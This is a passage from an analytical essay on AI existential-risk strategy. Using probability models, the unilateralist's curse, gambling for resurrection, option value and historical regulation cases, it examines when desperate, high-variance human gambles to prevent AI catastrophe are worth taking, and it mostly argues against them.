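He also thought that untested plans in a field as unfamiliar as AI fail far more often than their inventors expect. Even a plan that looked certain to him might have a 50% chance of working, and one that seemed to have a 40% chance would have none. He compared this to rocketry, where an engineer's misunderstanding is much more likely to make the rocket explode early than to make it fly further. In the threshold formula, a strange new plan widens the spread but also lowers the mean, which can cancel the benefit of the wider spread.

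Finally, he expected such schemes to do damage. They appeal to people who dismiss every objection by saying that humanity is doomed anyway, and they take resources from work that could exploit unexpected good news. He argued that if humanity survives, it will be because something turned out better than expected and people were able to take advantage of it. Dishonesty would make that harder, because nobody would believe the advocates when they most needed cooperation.

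His later proposals are consistent with this. In 2025 he and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for an international halt to developing more powerful AI. Such a halt, if it worked, would narrow the range of outcomes.

### Playing to outs

Ladish thought his strategy was the same as Yudkowsky's and objected mainly to the name, which reminded him of terminally ill patients accepting death. He wanted people to stay as attentive and hopeful as a *Magic* player who could still draw a winning card (an "out"), while admitting that most possible games end in defeat.

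His advice is less reckless than the card-game comparison suggests. Since nobody has a reliable out for AI, he expected people to spend most of their time looking for one. They might recruit talented researchers, or look for better alignment methods or for policies that allow more time and reduce racing between developers. He thought any successful plan would probably need several things to go right, and that it was reasonable to work on one of them even if the others looked unlikely. But he rejected crazy or violent plans because most of them wouldn't work.

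The main difficulty is that people do not know all their outs, whereas a *Magic* player can list the cards left in the deck. A commenter on *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* pointed out that an advocate who plays to the outs she can think of may destroy others she never noticed. For example, a harmful plan to slow AI down can look rational to someone who assumes, perhaps without realizing it, that nobody has a better approach or will find one.

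Another commenter observed that one way things could go well is that the situation is less dire than it looks. AI systems of roughly human ability might be easy to align, or an alarming demonstration might persuade governments to act. Someone who may have misjudged the danger usually does better to strengthen their general position than to stake everything on one chance of success.

Suppose an advocate is 90% sure that ordinary efforts leave humanity a 1% chance of survival, and gives the remaining 10% to a more hopeful view on which they leave a 70% chance. Her overall estimate of the chance of survival is 7.9%, and 7 percentage points of that come from the hopeful view. A gamble that succeeds 5% of the time and otherwise ends in extinction would raise the chance from 1% to 5% if the bleak view were correct. But it would lower her overall estimate from 7.9% to 5%, because it would give up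 the 70% chance of survival that humanity has if the hopeful view is correct.

Ladish replied in the discussion that people without a plan for winning will probably lose, and that in most worlds where humanity wins, somebody found a remaining way to win and pursued it. This is a good reason to look for long shots, but many long shots do little harm when they fail. One participant in the discussion of Yudkowsky's announcement suggested trying to win elections, starting with a test campaign of a month or two in one or two small districts. The plan was very unlikely to change the world, but a failed attempt would have wasted only a few months. When another participant proposed reviving plans that people had rejected as too risky, someone answered that a desperate plan is more attractive if its failure doesn't destroy the futures that still had hope.

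Some harmful plans would achieve little even if they worked. Another contributor thought it worth considering making human life seriously worse to save the whole future, but not to gain three more years. Counting any delay as success can make a gamble look much better than it is. In the formula at the start of this section, g is the chance of lasting survival, so a plan with a 50% chance of gaining three years should have a g much lower than 50%, unless someone can use those years to make lasting survival more likely.

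### Why destructive plans have an advantage

Doing great damage is easier than solving a hard problem. One act of sabotage can wreck years of cooperation between AI companies and safety researchers. A commenter on *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* concluded that a call for bold action needs to inspire many good plans for every dangerous one. If one destructive plan does as much harm as 50 useful plans do good, a slogan that inspires 40 useful plans and one destructive plan does net harm.

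Ladish accepted the concern but thought that people drawn to rash, destructive plans tend to carry them out badly. He cited Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. He was more worried about a shortage of good plans, and reported that a leading alignment researcher had lost motivation after hearing repeatedly that every plan would fail. But incompetence is a weak safeguard, since Aum's attack still killed people, and a failed plan to prevent extinction can start a conflict or discredit everyone who shares the planner's concern.

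### Several gambles at once

No single person decides when humanity gambles, though the argument for bold moves assumes one does. Suppose five companies or governments independently take a bold step, each with a 10% chance of causing an irreversible disaster. Each may truthfully describe the risk it is taking as 10%, but the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%.

Independent gambles can reduce overall variance when one gamble's gains offset another's losses, as when a company's departments each risk part of the budget. In the forum discussion of failing firms, one participant argued that independent gambles average out in this way, using the example of a group of AI companies taking a bet with a 90% chance of losing control and a 10% chance of gaining tools that would end the danger. But one company's gains can't offset another's loss of control, and if several companies take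 this bet at the same time, at least one will almost certainly lose control.

Supporters can answer that successes accumulate too. Suppose each of the five gambles has a 10% chance of disaster, a 10% chance of saving humanity and an 80% chance of changing nothing. If the first disaster or success is final, each outcome has a 34% chance. If a disaster can still undo an earlier success, the chance of disaster is 41% and the chance of a lasting success is 26%. Taking all five gambles is therefore a good idea only if a success would prevent later disasters, for example by giving the winner both the means and the authority to stop everyone else.

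These figures assume that the risks are independent. If all five actors rely on the same mistaken theory, they will succeed or fail together, and the chance of disaster stays near 10%. Coordination can lower the risk more directly, since the five could agree to take only the best of their gambles. A commenter on Ladish's post doubted that a slogan could produce such coordination, and imagined 100 people without shared leadership playing to their outs and getting in one another's way.

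### The unilateralist's curse

The number of actors matters even if all of them want the best for everyone and none would knowingly take a bad gamble. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, give the example of Thomas Austin, who released a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many people could have done so before him, but only one person had to think it harmless for it to happen. The rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

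In their model, N people can each carry out an initiative whose true value to the world is V. None of them knows V. Each forms an estimate equal to V plus a random error, and acts if the estimate is positive. If F(x) is the probability that an error is at most x, one person refrains with probability F(−V). All N refrain with probability F(−V) raised to the power N, so the chance that somebody acts is

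P(someone acts) = 1 − F(−V)ᴺ.

The table uses an initiative with a true value of −1 and normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1.

| People able to act | Chance that someone acts |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 5 | 58% |
| 10 | 82% |

The group in the model acts too often, even though nobody in it is selfish or biased towards action. This happens because the most optimistic estimate determines whether the group acts, and the highest of several estimates tends to be too high. The same effect in auctions is called the winner's curse, in which the winning bidder is often the one who has most overestimated the item's value.

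The apparent value of a desperate gamble depends on how likely the gambler thinks doom is, which adds another source of error. Suppose the best estimate of doom from the available evidence is 60%, and five advocates make independent estimates that scatter around it with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. On average, the highest of the five estimates will be about 72%. The advocate who made it has the strongest reason to gamble and is also the most likely to have overestimated the danger.

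Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people who could each act alone become less likely to do so, by enough to cancel the group's bias. They can pool their evidence, defer to a majority vote or require a higher estimate before acting. In one version of the model, both the true values and the errors follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In a group of two, each person should act only if their estimate is above 0.54, and in a group of four, only if it is above 1. As an example of a collective decision, the paper cites American microbiologists' 1974 agreement to pause recombinant DNA research, which held until a conference settled on safety guidelines in February 1975.

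The unilateralist's curse can also block good initiatives. If a plan needs everyone's consent, the most pessimistic participant can stop it, as when one permanent member of the United Nations Security Council vetoes a resolution. An AI treaty that every major power has to sign could fail the same way. Acting alone is therefore suspect whether it means launching a gamble or vetoing an agreement that most participants think would help.

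Bostrom and colleagues admit that history does not clearly support their principle. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most others with access to them would presumably have kept them secret. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that successful mavericks may be more memorable than harmful ones, and that past societies may have discouraged independent action so strongly that the curse did some good by offsetting this. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* bases its objection on their admission about history. But history is a poor guide to gambles with human extinction, because nobody would survive a failed one to record it.

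*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* considers people who learn from what others do, which the basic model assumes they ignore. If nine competent groups could have taken a bold step and chose not to, their restraint is evidence that the step is a bad idea. A tenth group that takes this into account is less likely to blunder. The evidence is weaker if the nine never considered the step, or held back only because the law or their employers would have punished them.

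### Gambling for resurrection

Some gamblers have little to lose because other people will bear the loss, and economists and political scientists call their behaviour gambling for resurrection. Suppose a bank owes its depositors $100 million and has only $90 million. If it closes today, the owners get nothing and the depositors lose $10 million. The owners could instead stake $20 million on a fair coin flip. If they win, the bank has $110 million, which repays the depositors and leaves $10 million for the owners. If they lose, it has $70 million and the depositors lose $30 million. The flip gives the owners an average gain of $5 million and raises the depositors' average loss from $10 million to $15 million.

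*Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection* (Downs and Rocke, 1994) applied the idea to heads of state, who usually know more than voters do about a foreign intervention. According to the summary in *Risky but Rational* (Goemans and Fey, 2008), voters in the model can't observe how good a leader's reasons for war are, and the way they reward and punish leaders under that uncertainty gives some leaders an incentive to take risks.

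Goemans and Fey show that the incentive can exist even when everyone has the same information. In their model, a leader needs the support of more than half of n people, each of whom supports the leader with probability s. A better outcome in war raises s. The leader's chance of staying in office is approximately Φ(√n(s − ½)), which has the same form as the threshold formula, with one half as the threshold. If n is 200 and s is 0.45, that chance is 24%. A gamble that moves s to 0.35 or 0.55 with equal probability raises it to 39%, even though the average outcome of the war is no better.

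Their main evidence is Germany's decision in January 1917 to begin unrestricted submarine warfare, sinking merchant ships without warning. By the end of 1916 German leaders expected to lose a long war. The submarines might force Britain to negotiate within months, but they would probably also bring the United States into the war. The chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, had long opposed the campaign as an all-or-nothing gamble with Germany's existence. When he asked where the country would stand if the admirals were mistaken, they asked where he expected it to stand that autumn if, without the submarines, exhaustion forced Germany to beg for peace. Smith gave Frock much the same answer about the last $5,000.

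But the danger to Germany's leaders was different from the danger to the country. Goemans and Fey argue that the leaders needed to win territory and payments to reward the working classes for their sacrifices, because they refused to offer political reform instead. They feared that a disappointing peace would end the monarchy and their own privileges. British leaders faced similar pressure but were willing to extend the right to vote, so a disappointing peace threatened them less. Germany launched the campaign on 1 February, and President Wilson asked Congress to declare war on 2 April. Goemans and Fey present this as one detailed case rather than a statistical test, so it shows that the incentive can operate at the highest level of government but not how often it does.

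Someone who gambles with human extinction would die along with everyone else, so the incentive to gamble is weaker than it is for the owners of a bank, but it still exists. An AI company about to lose its lead, an official about to lose office and an old man hoping that AI will cure ageing all face a private loss that humanity does not share. Each may sincerely say that there is nothing left to lose. Testing that claim requires estimating humanity's chance of survival if nobody takes the gamble and the company falls behind, the official leaves office or the old man dies.

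## How time and government action change the calculation

Humanity's chance of survival without a gamble depends partly on how long governments have to act. If the chance of intervention is 5% each year, it is about 14% over three years and 64% over 20. The same gamble can therefore be worth taking on a short timeline and a mistake on a long one. A simple model with round numbers illustrates how large the difference can be, but real values would have to come from evidence about how governments behave.

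### A model of intervention over time

Let T be the timeline in years, and let h be the chance that governments intervene forcefully in any one year if they have not yet done so. They fail to act in all T years with probability (1 − h)ᵀ, so the chance that they act in time is

q = 1 − (1 − h)ᵀ.

Let s be the chance of survival if governments intervene, and b the chance if they don't. The default chance of survival is then

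D = b + (s − b)q.

Intervention doesn't guarantee survival, because a government may intervene badly or later repeal its own law. Humanity could also survive without intervention if AI systems turn out to be easy to align. The table uses h = 5%, s = 80% and b = 10%.

| Years left | Chance of intervention in time | Default chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14% | 20% |
| 5 | 23% | 26% |
| 10 | 40% | 38% |
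| 20 | 64% | 55% |
| 40 | 87% | 71% |

People often mistakenly use b where they should use D. MIRI's *The Problem*, for example, argues that human extinction is the default outcome if governments do not intervene to halt development. That is a claim about b, and someone can accept it and still think that humanity has a lot to lose. If b were zero, the default chance of survival would fall only from 55% to 51% with 20 years left, but from 20% to 11% with three years left. Anyone who quotes a high probability of doom to support a gamble should therefore say whether they are assuming that governments do nothing.

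In the model, an intervention in the final year works as well as one in the first. If a law needs two years to take effect, governments have to pass it at least two years before dangerous systems arrive. The default chance of survival would then be 13.5% with three years left and 52% with 20, so the delay lowers the chance proportionally more when timelines are short.

### How good a gamble has to be

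The earlier condition for a worthwhile gamble still applies, with D as the chance of survival it has to beat. Let w be the gamble's chance of success, and let r now be the share of D that remains if it fails. As before, success guarantees survival. The gamble is worth taking if

w > D(1 − r)/(1 − rD).

If failure causes doom at once, r is zero and the gamble needs a chance of success above the default chance, D, which is 20% with three years left and 55% with 20 years left. If half of the default chance remains after a failure, the gamble needs more than 11% and 38%, respectively. In both cases, a gamble with a 30% chance of success is worth taking with three years left and a mistake with 20. It becomes a mistake when more than about six and a half years are left if failure causes doom, and when more than about 14 years are left if half of the default chance remains.

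A failed gamble can also make governments less willing to act, or unwilling to take up the subject again. The table gives the chance of success a gamble needs to be worth taking, depending on what its failure would do.

| Effect of failure | Needed with 3 years left | Needed with 20 years left |
|---|---|---|
| Causes doom at once | 20% | 55% |
| Rules out any later intervention | 11% | 50% |
| Halves the default chance of survival | 11% | 38% |
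| Halves the yearly chance of intervention | 6% | 27% |

With 20 years left, losing any prospect of intervention is almost as bad as immediate doom, because most of the default chance of survival comes from governments. A failed gamble that alienates governments does much less harm with three years left, because they were unlikely to act in that time anyway. If a gamble has a 30% chance of success and failure would halve the yearly chance of intervention rather than eliminate it, the gamble is worth taking on both timelines, though only narrowly on the longer one.

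On the long timeline, an all-or-nothing gamble remains a mistake even under fairly pessimistic assumptions about governments. With 20 years left and s and b at their original values, a gamble that has a 30% chance of success and causes doom if it fails is a mistake as long as h is above 1.7%. With h at 5%, it is a mistake as long as s is above 41%. If h is 3% and s is 60%, the default chance of survival is 33%, so the gamble is still a mistake, but only by three percentage points.

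### When the chance of intervention itself varies

Many variance-increasing policies change how likely governments are to act, rather than settling the outcome outright. Suppose the unpredictable candidate for head of the AI regulator is equally likely to double the yearly chance of intervention, from 5% to 10%, or to reduce it to zero permanently. The average is 5%, the same as under the predictable candidate, who would leave the chance unchanged.

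| Years left | Survival if h stays at 5% | Survival if h becomes 0% or 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.5% | 13.5% |
| 3 | 20.0% | 19.5% |
| 10 | 38% | 33% |
| 20 | 55% | 41% |
| 40 | 71% | 44% |

The harm from the unpredictable candidate is almost zero with three years left but 14 percentage points with 20, because each increase in h does less good than the one before. Over 20 years, raising h from zero to 5% raises the chance of intervention from zero to 64%. Raising it again to 10% adds only another 24 percentage points, because in many cases where the more active official would act, governments would have acted at some point anyway. Over three years the two increases add 14 and 13 points, so the effects of an equal decrease and increase in h nearly cancel.

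For small spreads, the loss of survival is approximately

½(s − b) T(T − 1)(1 − h)ᵀ⁻² Var(h).

In the example Var(h) is 0.0025, and the formula gives a loss of 0.5 points at three years and 13 at 20, close to the exact figures. The loss grows with time because of the factor T(T − 1), which is zero at one year, when there is only one chance to act and only the average matters. The factor (1 − h)ᵀ⁻² eventually shrinks the loss. If the official would move h to either 2.5% or 7.5%, the loss is 3.4 points at 20 years and 5.3 at 40, but only 2.4 at 100, by which time governments would probably have acted in either case. It is worse if h could fall to zero, because governments would then never act, however long they had.

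This result differs from the threshold formula, in which a wider spread helps whenever the average outcome falls short. The world with three years left has only a 20% chance of survival, yet spreading h, the yearly chance of intervention, lowers that chance slightly. Variance in a quantity benefits a world that is likely to fail only if a large improvement in that quantity helps more than an equally large setback hurts, which isn't true of h.

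The length of the official's influence matters as much as its direction. If h were drawn afresh every year, with equal chances of zero and 10%, the chance of intervention over 20 years would be 64%, the same as with a steady 5%. If a new official took over every four years with the same odds, the chance of survival would be 53%. It falls to 41% only if the first official's effect lasts all 20 years. So an advocate worried about an erratic appointee should ask how soon somebody else could reverse the appointee's decisions.

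The unpredictable candidate might also raise the average yearly chance of intervention. Suppose he is equally likely to make that chance zero or 20%, which doubles the average to 10%. With three years left, the chance of survival rises from 20% to 27%, but with 20 years left it falls from 55% to 45%. Raising the 20% figure could not make up the loss over 20 years, because even if intervention were certain in the good case, the average chance of survival would be only 45%.

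However, not knowing h, the yearly chance that governments act, also lowers the default chance of survival. An advocate who can't tell whether h is 10% or zero should put the default chance of survival over 20 years at 41%. Using the average of 5% would give 55% and make every gamble look worse than it is. Opponents of gambles make this mistake when they use a single best guess for h.

### When the conclusion reverses

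The case against variance assumes that intervention helps, but governments may act badly. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) describes a conflict that any intervention would face. Some risks call for more control, such as restricting the most advanced models to governments and trusted parties, but concentration of power may call for wider access to AI and more transparency about how governments and laboratories use it. The paper's author is particularly worried about this last risk, which an intervention could make worse.

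Suppose the chance of survival is 40% without intervention and only 10% with it. The default chance of survival is then lower on longer timelines, at 36% with three years left and 21% with 20, because governments have longer to do damage. A gamble with a 30% chance of success that causes doom if it fails is now a mistake with three years left but worth taking with 20. The unpredictable official also becomes attractive. With 20 years left, making h either zero or 10% raises survival from 21% to 27%, because it raises the chance that governments never intervene.

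Intervention may also be harmless but help little. If s is 20% and b is 10%, the default chance of survival with 20 years left is 16%, so the 30% gamble offers better odds. More time can never raise the default chance above 20%. An argument for patience therefore needs an explanation of how intervention would prevent doom, as well as evidence that governments would intervene.

Uncertainty about the quality of intervention has no effect by itself. If s is equally likely to be 60% or 100%, the default chance of survival is the same as if s were certainly 80%, because D rises by the same amount for each percentage point of s. But a correlation between quality and frequency does change the result. In the example of the official who makes h either zero or 10%, survival over 20 years is 41% if s is 80% in both cases. It rises to 45% if the active version of the official would be more skilful, with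 s at 90%, and falls to 32% if the active version would be clumsy, with s at 60%.

Variance becomes attractive if governments can undo bad results. Suppose a law is equally likely to raise or lower the chance of survival by 10 percentage points. On average, it adds nothing if it is permanent, but it adds 5 points if governments keep it when it works and repeal it before it does harm. If the possible effects were 20 points either way, the repealable law would add 10. The holder of a stock option benefits from volatility in the same way, because she profits if the price rises and can let the option lapse if it falls. Mandler (2017) similarly argues that greater risk raises expected output if people use a technology intensively when it turns out to be productive and cut back when it doesn't.

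In the break-even formula, r is near 1 when bad results can be undone. With 20 years left and 90% of the default chance surviving a failure, a gamble needs an 11% chance of success, compared with 20% when three years are left and failure causes doom. More time makes irreversible gambles worse, but it can make correctable experiments better because it leaves time to correct them. The people who would make the corrections must also still be able to do so. For example, an official who abolishes incident reporting removes some of the evidence that might persuade a successor to restore it.

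### The value of keeping a choice open

Since the 1970s, economists have studied how irreversibility affects decisions. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that uncertainty about an activity's environmental costs can, in certain important cases, reduce its net benefits, and that efficient policy will then generally restrict the activity. The usual example is clearing a forest for farming, which the owner can put off but cannot undo.

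The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, works through such a case. Clearing the forest immediately is worth 200, and clearing it later is worth 140. Keeping it is worth 320 if it turns out to contain something valuable and 60 if it doesn't, and the two outcomes are equally likely. An owner who has to commit today would clear it, since keeping it for good is worth only 190 on average. But an owner who can wait to find out what the forest contains would do better to wait, then keep it if it is valuable and clear it if it isn't, which is worth 230 on average.

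Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the general formula. If K is the later value of keeping the forest and C the later value of clearing it, the option value of waiting is

E[max(K, C)] − max(E[K], E[C]).

The first term is the average result of choosing after the facts are known. The second is the result of choosing in advance whichever action is better on average. In the example they are 230 and 190, so the option is worth 40. By Jensen's inequality, the difference is never negative. This doesn't depend on risk aversion, so it applies to an advocate who cares only about the probability of survival.

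Fisher also showed that this formula is equivalent to one that Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck use for business investment. Their account emphasizes the firm's option to postpone, while the environmental account emphasizes the owner's benefit from information. Neither is useful without the other, because waiting helps only if new information arrives before the decision-maker commits.

An advocate considering a gamble on AI is in a similar position to the owner of the forest. Suppose she has 20 years and thinks the yearly chance of intervention is equally likely to be zero or 10%. She could take a gamble that has a 30% chance of success and causes doom if it fails. Gambling now gives a 30% chance of survival, and never gambling gives 41%. But if ten years pass without intervention, she should lower her probability that the yearly chance is 10% from 50% to 26%. Her default chance of survival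 is then 22%, so the gamble becomes worth taking. Waiting ten years and gambling only if governments have not acted gives a 46% chance of survival, which is higher than gambling now or never gambling.

Waiting until the last possible moment would do better still, at 52%, if the gamble remained available and the advocate knew when that moment was, but neither is likely. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* points out that delay often reduces an action's benefits gradually and sometimes misses a key window. Delay can be better only if the later decision will be better informed or the action will become more worthwhile. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, states a similar rule for firms, which should commit to an irreversible project only when deferring it costs more than the expected value of the information gained by waiting.

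If h is 5%, waiting a year gives the advocate a 5% chance of exchanging a 30% chance of survival for an 80% chance, so waiting is worth it unless the gamble's chance of success would fall below about 27% in the meantime. This is true whether three years are left or 20, so a short timeline alone is not a reason to gamble now. Someone who wants to gamble now should be able to explain why the gamble will soon become unavailable or much less likely to work, for example because a vote will not come again or a laboratory is about to publish its model's weights.

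Doing nothing can also have irreversible effects. The OECD chapter considers the argument that governments should postpone climate controls until the science improves. Spending on controls may be unrecoverable, but so is the warming during the delay, and a proper decision tree has to include both. *Radical Optionality* similarly argues that delaying action on AI has its own risks, even though disagreement about the technology's future makes delay tempting. A temporary halt to AI development that governments can lift may preserve more choices than continued development, but the money and political support it uses can't be recovered.

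Few studies have estimated option value in practice. The OECD chapter reports a study of Costa Rican forests in which uncertainty justified more conservation, but option value mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth. By contrast, in a survey of 158 people about water quality at Clear Lake in Iowa, the cost of committing before learning more was over 75% of the average amount respondents would pay. The AI illustration is closer to the Costa Rican case. The option to postpone the gamble for ten years adds about 5 percentage points to the chance of survival, while changing s from 80% to 20% can move the default by nearly 40 points.

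### When policy responds to risk

A fixed yearly chance of intervention ignores the possibility that governments react to danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, model a planner who does react. At every moment the planner decides how much consumption society should give up for safety. The hazard rate δ, which is the chance of an existential catastrophe per unit of time, follows

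δ = δ̄ Aᵅ xᵝ,

where A is the level of technology, x is the share of possible consumption that people keep, and δ̄ is a constant. Better technology raises the hazard if x stays the same, but because β is larger than α, a society can lower the hazard by keeping its consumption level and spending all further gains on safety. Adding up the hazard over all future time gives the cumulative risk X. The chance that a catastrophe never happens is e⁻ˣ, with X in the exponent, and this is above zero only if the hazard eventually falls fast enough to keep X finite.

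At first the planner gives up no consumption for safety, because people are poor enough that extra consumption is worth a lot to them and the future they would be protecting is worth comparatively little. As they grow richer, extra consumption becomes worth less to them and the future worth more, and after a certain date the planner restricts more and more. The hazard rises and then falls, a pattern Trammell and Aschenbrenner call an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar one in pollution. Long-run survival is possible only if the value of additional consumption declines quickly enough as people get richer.

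Their simulation starts in 1949. In it, the hazard is 0.1% a year today and begins to fall about 25 years from now, and the chance of long-term survival from today is about 65%. They chose several inputs to match estimates from other research and others to make the curve easy to see, so the 65% is an example rather than a forecast.

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, even an ideal government does nothing for a long time and then acts decisively. Early inaction is therefore weak evidence that a government will never act, which matters to anyone whose reason for gambling is that governments have done little so far. Trammell and Aschenbrenner regard the complete absence of early safety measures as a potentially unappealing feature of the model, and note that a small change to the hazard function would allow some measures to begin sooner. But a government that never intended to act would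 also do nothing in the early years, so the model gives no way to tell which kind of government one has.

Their conclusion about time is almost the opposite of what a constant h implies, which is that every additional year before dangerous systems arrive gives governments another chance to act. In their basic model, speeding up all technology makes survival more likely, because humanity spends less time at each dangerous level of technology and sooner becomes rich enough to pay for safety. In the simulation, jumping ahead by ten years raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. Stopping all technological progress would leave a constant hazard, which makes a catastrophe inevitable in the long run.

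The two conclusions differ because of what drives policy. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety policy improves over time at a rate that doesn't depend on technology. The hazard after t years is A/(1 + t)², where A is the level of technology. If A grows like the square root of 1 + t, cumulative risk is 2 and the chance of survival is 14%. If A grows like (1 + t) to the power of 1.5, policy improves too slowly to offset it, so cumulative risk is infinite and the chance of survival is zero. A legislature that passes one technology law each decade resembles this example, while one that tightens the rules whenever systems become more capable is closer to the planner.

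In slides for a January 2025 conference, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) listed the assumptions needed to apply their result to transformative AI. The first is that AI speeds up technology in general. The second is that the hazard depends mainly on the level of technology, or increases not much faster than in proportion to the speed of development. The third is that policymakers balance consumption and safety optimally. Someone who accepts all three assumptions should prefer faster AI development even if their only goal is to reduce risk. The result has no implications for how strictly to regulate the use of AI, or for whether to slow particular kinds of AI development.

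The second condition is doubtful for AI, because much of the danger may come from developing new systems rather than from existing ones. If each new technology carries a fixed risk no matter how quickly it arrives, as in Russian roulette, then speeding up development doesn't change the cumulative risk, and stopping before the most dangerous technologies reduces it. In the abstract of a later version, released in December, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) write that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically positive and may easily be high if some risky technology already exists.

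Critics have mostly attacked the assumption of optimal policy. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of an earlier draft, a commenter quoted the researcher Carl Shulman's objection that treating policy as a single decision by the whole world assumes away almost all of the problem. Shulman argued that a world that made decisions this way would spend nothing on detonating nuclear weapons in war, so it would have no nuclear arsenals, and it would have learned enough from SARS to stop COVID-19. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy can weaken or overturn their result, but argue that the failure would have to be severe and lasting.

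Another participant in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* asked why many of the graphs covered hundreds of years when discussions of AI risk usually concern the next 20 to 100. A planner who begins to act in 25 years is no help if dangerous systems arrive in ten. The model supports including a government response in the default, but it provides little evidence about whether that response would come in time.

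### If alarm grows with capability

Governments may become more willing to act as AI systems become more capable, because systems that are close to being dangerous might cause serious accidents, put large numbers of people out of work or frighten generals. Governments could also become less willing, since AI companies may gain political influence as they grow, and armies and economies may come to depend on their products. The table compares the default chance of survival under three patterns, again with s = 80% and b = 10%.

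| Yearly chance of intervention | 3 years left | 20 years left |
|---|---|---|
| 5% throughout | 20% | 55% |
| 2%, rising to 20% in the last three years | 44% | 55% |
| 6%, falling to zero in the last three years | 10% | 56% |

The patterns differ little with 20 years left, but a lot with three. If alarm grows with capability, a 30% gamble that causes doom if it fails is a mistake on both timelines, because even the short one includes the years when governments are most likely to act. If governments instead lose the ability or will to act, the gamble becomes more attractive as danger approaches. Advocates who expect a short timeline therefore need to know how governments respond to warnings at least as much as they need to know when the danger will arrive.

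An advocate who expects dangerous systems within three years can partly check whether alarm grows with capability, because if it does, some should already be visible. If none is, governments may be slower to react than she hoped, which favours the gamble, or dangerous systems may be further away than she thinks, which counts against it. Alarm may also come too late if capabilities jump so suddenly that nobody can control the first frightening system.

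How much governments accomplish in the last few years also depends on what they have prepared. A participant in the discussion of *Our current big stupid* describes working on ways to improve a government's ability to detect and respond to AI emergencies. Suppose such work raised the chance of intervention in each of the last three years from 20% to 30%. Without any policy that increases variance, the default chance of survival would rise from 44% to 56% with three years left, and from 55% to 63% with 20 years left.

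## How likely governments are to act forcefully, and how well

Emergency planning helps only if somebody in government uses the plans and uses them sensibly. The yearly chance of forceful intervention and the chance that the intervention helps therefore need separate estimates.

### Four earlier cases

Governments have restricted dangerous technologies and activities before, after very different waits.

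| Case | What prompted action | Time to action | Form of the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear materials | The atomic bombings of 1945 | One year for US law, 25 for a global treaty | Federal ownership at home, then a treaty with inspections |
| Gain-of-function research | Laboratory-altered bird flu in 2011, US laboratory accidents in 2014 | Three years from the experiments, a few months from the accidents | A pause in new federal funding |
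| Ozone-destroying chemicals | A scientific warning in 1974, the ozone hole in 1985 | 13 years from the warning, two from the hole | A treaty limiting production and trade |
| COVID-19 | The virus's spread in early 2020 | Weeks | Closures and travel bans with legal penalties |

The United States quickly put nuclear material under federal control, but international control took much longer. In 1946 Congress gave the federal government ownership of the uranium and plutonium that can fuel a bomb. A plan for international control failed at the United Nations, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force only in 1970. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 or more countries might have nuclear weapons during the 1970s, but only nine have them today. The treaty probably deserves some of the credit, but it was difficult to uphold. In their Knight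 First Amendment Institute essay on extraordinary intervention, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan say its demands included decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. They think the treaty was enforceable, to the extent that it was, because enriched uranium is hard to make and hard to replace in a bomb.

Gain-of-function research alters viruses in ways that can make them spread more easily or cause worse disease. In October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for such work on influenza, SARS and MERS. The pause affected about 20 projects, and officials later let roughly half continue. It did not bind privately funded laboratories or other countries, and nobody can tell whether it prevented an accident. In December 2017 the government replaced it with a review process.

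The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the clearest success. Chemists had warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but governments agreed to a global treaty only after scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined, production of the main chemicals fell by about 99%, and the ozone layer is recovering. Few companies made the chemicals, and they could develop substitutes, whereas a company that gives up building a more capable AI system has no equivalent product to sell.

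COVID-19 shows that governments may act forcefully without acting well. Within weeks, most governments imposed restrictions that few people had thought possible in peacetime. New Zealand closed its border in March 2020 and had fewer deaths than usual that year. Other countries acted late, changed course repeatedly or kept schools closed for a long time. The World Health Organization estimates that the pandemic caused about 15 million excess deaths worldwide in 2020 and 2021. The same governments also helped produce vaccines in under a year.

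These cases can't show how often governments intervene, because each is well known for what governments did. Estimating that would require a list of every technology that experts called dangerous, including the ones governments ignored. Forceful action also isn't always wise. Kapoor and Narayanan recount that the US government once restricted the export of encryption software and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and commerce.

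The cases are more useful as evidence about timing. In all four, governments acted forcefully only after a visible event, and scientific warnings alone led to partial measures at most. This is discouraging if the first unmistakable sign of dangerous AI is an irreversible disaster, but governments may have a chance to respond if smaller accidents come first.

### AI laws in force

As of December 2026, the EU's AI Act is the law closest to forceful intervention in AI. Since August, the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a developer to withdraw a model from the European market. Withdrawing a leading model might change the course of AI development, though the company could continue its work elsewhere. Politicians could also weaken the law before the Commission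 makes much use of it. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post about governments' response to AI incidents, described Europe in September as rethinking the act.

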